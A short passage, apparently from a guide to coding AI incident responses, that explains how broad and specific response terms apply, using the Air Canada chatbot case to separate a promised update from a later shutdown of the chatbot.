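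Because the terms run from general to specific, a coder can use a broad one when a source is vague and a narrower one when it gives details. For Air Canada, the promised update would be a measure to reduce likelihood. If the airline confirmed that it had switched the chatbot off, an editor could add a separately dated measure that halted the source of the risk and keep the entry for the earlier promise.
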